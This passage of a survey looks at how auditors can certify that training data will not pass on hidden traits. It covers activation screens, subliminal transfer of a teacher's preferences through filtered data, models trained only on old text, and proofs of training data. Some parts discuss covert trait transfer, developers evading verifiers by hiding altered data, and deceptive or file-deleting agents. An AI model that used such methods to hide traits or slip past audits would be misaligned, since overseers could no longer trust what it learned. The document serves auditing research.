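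Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked sentences contain what the model learned from. They used only cases that a model got right with the relevant sentences in its training data and wrong without them. Depending on the construction, 30% to 86% of the best method's top ten sentences contained the target construction. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. A simple word search did better on reflexives such as "himself", with a perfect score.

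Many of the other top sentences were partly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". But for facts learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of one leading method's top sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. An auditor who read the top ten and didn't find the fact stated could easily conclude, wrongly, that the training set didn't contain it.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a more exact calculation, which traces a document's influence through every step of one training run. Researchers can check its predictions by retraining with the same data order. The predictions are valid only if, under the training recipe used, small changes in the data have smooth effects on the model.

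### Screening data by its effect on activations

An auditor can also examine how the base model responds internally to the data before training on it. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Persona Matters* (2026) gives a recipe based on their work. A model answers 20 questions under instructions to show the trait, then under instructions to show its opposite. A judge discards answers that don't fit, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

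v = average with the trait − average with its opposite

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to screen data with such a vector. The auditor measures how far a training example moves the activations along *v*, compared with the base model's behaviour. A large difference suggests that training on the example would strengthen the trait. This method can catch examples that language-model filters miss, but someone has to name the trait first.

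A vector may also be a poor measure of the trait it is named after. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a sycophancy vector was only slightly better than chance (0.57, where guessing scores 0.5) at distinguishing advice that centred on pushing back from advice with no pushback.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions form early in pretraining and still work after later training. This fits Rosser and Lee's suspicion that fine-tuning often brings out traits a model can already express.

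In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed a screen that doesn't need a separate vector for each trait. They average the base model's activations over the training examples, add a multiple of this average to its activations while it answers test questions, and see how the answers change. They tried it on data that people and language models had screened for any mention of the target. A keyword check and a language-model judge both predicted no effect. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

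| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the right direction for three targets but badly underestimated the effect for Reagan. The control set explains much of the error for New York. Training on ordinary data lowered the rate to 0.8%, so the drop had little to do with the hidden preference.

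Wang and colleagues also chose the best result from a range of multiples, but an auditor who doesn't know the outcome can't tell which multiple is best. The screen took roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, but they haven't tested it on mixtures of biased and ordinary data. It helps with the circularity problem because training can disprove its predictions, just as it can disprove a human auditor's.

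### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Most of these tests require the auditor to know which trait to look for. In October 2026, Egan and colleagues published a method that doesn't. It uses several datasets from one teacher, on different tasks, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each. The change in parameters from dataset *j* is

Δⱼ = θⱼ − θ_base

The idea is that a teacher's trait affects all its data in much the same way, while the skills needed for coding, summarising and so on vary from task to task. The method therefore looks for a direction in which the average change is large compared with its spread:

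û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change and *S* is the covariance matrix, which records how the changes vary between datasets.

Suppose training on three datasets moves the model by 4, 10 and 4 units along a skill direction and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units along a perpendicular trait direction. The average change is 6 for the skill and 1 for the trait, so the average points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 8 for the skill and about 0.0067 for the trait. Dividing each average by the variance in the same direction gives 0.75 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the rescaled average points almost entirely towards the trait.

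Egan and colleagues prove that the method finds the trait under three assumptions:

- Every dataset transfers the trait in the same direction, and more consistently than any shared skill.
- The trait isn't needed for the tasks, so its strength doesn't rise and fall with the skills.
- The datasets vary enough for their task-specific effects to cancel out on average.

The part of the estimate that points away from the trait is then small. It accounts for at most about (ρ_trait / ρ_skill)² of the estimate's squared length, where ρ is the variance divided by the square of the average.

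They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with nine favourite animals and ten tasks, seven of them new to research on subliminal learning. The tasks included continuing lists of names or minerals, solving mathematics problems and summarising news. A language-model judge removed possible references to the animal, including names such as Lionel and Leo from the lion-loving teacher's lists. Students of a neutral teacher served as controls, and each condition used five seeds. Some preference transferred through every task, but the amount varied. In the news summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

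To test the estimated direction, the researchers calculated it from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. At a suitable strength, this removed the preference, and the model still did its task about as well. Pushing much further along the same line made the model mention the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An auditor could discover the trait this way without knowing what to ask, although pushing even further produced gibberish.

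At those strengths, the edit reverses the original change instead of enlarging it, so one might expect the model to avoid the animal. The model also named the animal when asked which animal it disliked. The direction may therefore represent the animal as a subject more than the teacher's fondness for it.

The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no unusual trait. Egan and colleagues state that it "does not certify that this direction is a trait or disposition", and a person has to interpret the result. Either a preference or a consistent writing style could produce a direction. Running the method on ten datasets from the neutral teacher would show what it returns when there is no unusual trait.

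They argue that it is mostly harmless if the assumptions fail, since a trait that transfers erratically won't appear reliably in the student. This seems too optimistic, because an agent that deletes files in only one kind of task is still dangerous. A trait can also help with the tasks, as deception might in business negotiations, and the method could then fail to distinguish it from a skill. The experiments covered only one base model and one small form of fine-tuning, and the teacher had the same instruction throughout. An auditor also needs several varied datasets known to come from the same teacher, which a single file of unknown origin can't provide.

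## Certifying by origin: dates, sources and training records

An auditor can sometimes certify a dataset from its origin, without reading it. The simplest way is to use dates. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, so text written before then can't describe it in any wording or language. This argument covers the euphemisms and stray paragraphs that a search would miss, and it doesn't require an estimate of recall, but it works only if every date is right.

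### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on text from before a cutoff date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. For finance, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChronoGPT-Instruct, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. A version that ends in 2007 can be tested on predicting the 2008 crash because its training data can't include accounts of it.

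A date cutoff removes direct statements of a later idea but leaves indirect evidence for it, which suits experiments on discovery. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The model's training data would still include the physics that Einstein started from.

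### How later text got in

Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases, but talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues write that this can happen when a modern document has the wrong date or an old book has a later introduction or footnotes. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages is another risk, because it sometimes inserts modern facts into old text.

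They nevertheless call such models "contamination-free by construction". The leaks contradict that as a general claim. It is more plausible for their own test, which used Python, first released in 1991, since a few stray pages about post-war Germany wouldn't teach a model to program. With example programs in its prompt, talkie solved some very simple problems, in one case by changing a plus sign to a minus.

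Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues, which often date a periodical by its first issue. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789.

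*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports the most thorough audit of a date cutoff. Kocur collected 298,102 Polish-language documents that catalogues dated between 1800 and 1918, and 331 of them contained the string "hitler". Kocur also found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern, in-copyright editions, none of which the date field had flagged.

Choosing the search terms took some historical knowledge. Kocur dropped "stalin", which was a surname in the 1914 press, and the Polish words for "tank" and "airport", which were already in use by 1918. Late dates were unreliable too, because a 1908 loan could run until 1968, and the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. Before the audit, a cleaning step had deleted the lines that held 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029, so much of the evidence was already gone.

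After training, Kocur checked the library records for the literary works and found 90 documents that were certainly too late for the corpus. They included a translation of Proust from the late 1930s. The library had classified translations by the period of the original work. Known and possible later text from this source made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. That is a larger share than the French text in GPT-2's training data (0.025%), from which the model learned to translate a little, although a translated novel may contain nothing about events after 1918. Kocur asks readers to understand "trained on pre-1918 text" as including this later text and an unknown further risk.

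The Ranke-4B team handled uncertain dates more cautiously. In an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), DGoettlich, who works on the project, explained that the team drops documents whose dates are marked as doubtful in the source. If a document has several possible dates, the team uses the latest.

### Asking the model about the future

Makers can also look for leaks by testing the finished model. He et al. asked their models to complete a list of American presidents and sentences about six major events. No version correctly answered anything about what happened after its cutoff, but on earlier facts the models got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right. This is good evidence against a large leak, though a test of twelve famous facts can't detect a small one.

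Luo and colleagues used 1,744 historical events. The strict score required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, and the relaxed score required only the detail.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
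| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

TimeCapsuleLLM showed no knowledge of later events, but it couldn't answer questions about earlier ones either. TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the events that its corpus could properly cover, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. The strict test also found no leaks in talkie, although talkie's makers had found several.

Kocur compared how well models predicted old and modern words. The largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for words from after 1918, a gap that two modern Polish models didn't show. The filter had searched for many of the modern words, so Kocur repeated the test with 14 that it hadn't searched for, such as "penicillin" and "helicopter", and got almost the same result. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the model answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

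### Modern models in the later stages of training

A model trained on old books can continue a text but doesn't naturally answer questions. Teaching it to answer them usually takes example dialogues, which modern models often write or select.

He and colleagues used more than 425,000 such examples, 67,136 of them written by GPT-3. They screened the examples with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and kept only those it rated most confidently as requiring no knowledge from after 1999. Their formal argument treats the remaining examples as if they dated from before the cutoff, but for this stage the certificate depends on a semantic audit whose recall they didn't measure. They acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may have made mistakes.

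*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a similar screen, in which a small GPT-5 model kept only "timeless" examples. The model's instructions treat the statement "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as timeless because it won't become outdated. React 18 is software released in 2022, so a model with an earlier cutoff could learn about it from an example that passed the screen.

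Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule that every answer in their examples could use only words from one old source passage, plus a short list of words like "the". But Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions, and a language model chose which answers to keep.

A model can pass on a habit just by choosing among another model's answers. Levine and colleagues had Claude score talkie's own answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude scored higher. After this training, a smaller version of talkie answered in listicles.

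### Traits a date can exclude

A cutoff works for traits that depend on a particular invention, event or person, such as knowledge of gene editing or opinions about ChatGPT. It doesn't work for a preference for owls, since Athenians put owls on their coins 2,500 years ago. People have written about lying, cruelty, fear of death and the inner life for about as long as literature has existed. Even stories about machines turning on their makers predate talkie's cutoff, since Karel Čapek published his play about a robot uprising in 1920.

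Old text can also bring in unwanted traits. Kocur's models reproduced antisemitic claims from the Polish press. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, warn that their model may have absorbed social attitudes from after 1913, which are much harder to detect than a date or a name.

### Records for text written by models

For traits as old as writing, an auditor can still argue from the source. If a model wrote the data, the date matters less than which model it was. A useful record for the owl company's file of chatbot answers would include:

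- the exact version of the chatbot and the base model it came from;
- its instructions and the prompts it answered;
- every filter applied afterwards, with the number of answers removed;
- the results of testing the chatbot for a preference for owls, with the error bound;
- the same details for any other model that wrote, edited or selected the data.

The base model matters because subliminal learning is usually strongest when teacher and student share one. Testing the chatbot gives the auditor evidence that doesn't depend on spotting owls in its answers, but the test may miss a weak preference or one that appears only in certain conversations.

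The record has to go back through every model involved. Luo and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy of their own 1913 model to write most of their questions, 287,860 in all. The date argument nearly covers these questions, because a model trained only on old text can pass on only what it learned from that text, but the copy had learned to write questions from Claude's 1,000 examples. For ChronoGPT-Instruct, the record goes back to GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI has never released.

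### The inheritance problem

Certifying a fine-tuning set does not certify what the base model had already learned. Kocur compared the Polish models with Bielik, a modern one whose developers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained it further on Polish. Even a perfect certificate for the Polish text would not cover anything Qwen2.5 had learned before. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a dishonest company could train on private data first and on the approved data second, then show the auditor only the approved data.

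One solution is to start from random parameters, as Kocur did and as Luo and colleagues did. Both also built their own tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because a tokenizer fitted to modern text has entries for modern words. Most researchers can't afford to pretrain a large model, so they have to make the narrower claim that fine-tuning added nothing related to the trait. They can test that claim by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model, but this comparison doesn't show that the fine-tuned model lacks the trait.

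### Is the certified dataset the one that was used?

An outsider also needs evidence that the developer trained on the certified files. Publishing the files lets anyone search them. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) noted in April that talkie's parameters were open but that he was still hoping its training data would be released.

Developers can show that a dataset hasn't changed by publishing its hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Kocur published a hash for each of the 298,102 documents and recorded the hashes of the final data files with every training run. This would expose later changes to the files, but an outsider still has to trust that the training program read those files. Because the models are so small, a sceptic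 could repeat the training, which cost about $67 for the largest model.

A developer with private data can publish one hash for the whole collection. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains the usual method, a Merkle tree. A program hashes each document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. To prove that a document is in a collection of 400 million, the developer needs to reveal only about 29 other hashes. Proving that a document is absent takes an extra step, such as sorting the hashes and showing the two that the missing one would fall between.

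Hashes are a poor basis for certifying that a trait is absent. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that even a slight change of wording prevents a match.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check a developer's account of the whole training run. They call any such protocol a proof-of-training-data. Theirs has four steps:

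1. The developer commits to a random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier tests every segment between checkpoints cheaply and retrains a few of them to see whether the results match.

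The cheap test relies on a temporary effect of training. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, memorisation is

M(d, W) = average error on documents kept out of training − error on *d*

It tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d* and then fade. If the claimed documents show no such peak, the developer probably didn't use them there. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

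The fixed seed addresses part of the inheritance problem, because a developer can't secretly start from a trained model. But the verifier must see all the data and parameters. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics without a proof of security, and they state that any check that uses much less compute than full retraining is nearly certain to miss a change to a few data points.

That is a serious weakness for a certificate of absence. If a developer adds owl stories to one of 1,000 segments and the verifier retrains ten, the verifier has a 1% chance of picking the altered one. If the developer spreads the stories over 300 segments, the verifier will almost certainly retrain at least one of them, but the stories may change each segment so little that the difference looks like ordinary hardware noise. The memorisation test doesn't help much either, because the declared documents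 would still show their peaks.

Liu and Sharma (2026) make this criticism of the 2023 method in *Training Witnesses* and propose recording every update instead. Their program stores fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after each update, in a signed chain that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also replays randomly chosen updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. A verifier can then ask whether a particular text was in the data. With the program running, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long.

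The program still checks only a sample of the updates, so it would probably miss a single dishonest one unless it replayed most of them. The practical version also assumes that developers can't forge or take apart a disguised program running on their own machines, which is a strong assumption about a well-funded company with a reason to cheat.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the underlying information, would remove the need for some of this trust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to the data and the model, and auditors can later request the result of any function computed on them. In principle, this would allow a semantic audit of secret data. Liu and Sharma think such proofs are usually too slow to be practical, citing a method that takes just under a second per update for a model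 with only 10 million parameters.

These methods can show at most that the developer used the declared data. Someone still has to establish that the declared data contains nothing related to the target trait.

### Membership inference

When a developer offers no records, an outsider can try membership inference, judging from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular document. Models tend to predict their training text slightly better than similar text that wasn't in the training set.

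*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) presents a careful version. The method divides a document into chunks, measures how well the model predicts each one, and combines the results into a score that gives extra weight to a few striking passages. It then compares this score with the scores of documents known to be absent from the training data. The p-value works as in the order test for benchmarks, with the absent documents in place of the shuffled orders. It therefore limits how often the method wrongly flags a document as training data, but not how often it misses a document that the model did train on.

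Niu and colleagues tried it on scientific papers and Pythia, a model whose training data is public. With false accusations held to 1%, the method detected 15.6% of the papers Pythia had trained on and missed the other 84.4%. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a paper was in the training data. After a negative result, the chance is still 46%:

0.844 / (0.844 + 0.99) ≈ 0.46

The method worked much better on medical records used for fine-tuning, detecting 53% of them at the same false positive rate. Niu and colleagues suggest that repeated training on the same text leaves a stronger signal. A document that a model was trained on only once, among billions of others, may leave almost none.

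Testing a whole collection is more sensitive. When half the papers in a collection of 100 were training data, the method flagged the collection nearly every time. But in a test on synthetic text with only 10% training documents, it flagged at most 26% of collections, and an auditor certifying absence usually needs to detect a share far below 10%.

The method also needs documents known to be absent from the training set, so an auditor has to certify one set of documents before testing another. Niu and colleagues suggest using text published after the model's release, but newer text differs from older text in subject and style, and a model may predict it worse for that reason alone. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites 2024 research that found membership inference barely beat chance on models like Pythia and traced earlier successes to this kind of mismatch. Niu and colleagues' main test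 on papers avoids this mismatch because the absent papers came from the same collection as the others, but an outsider testing a commercial model rarely has such a set.
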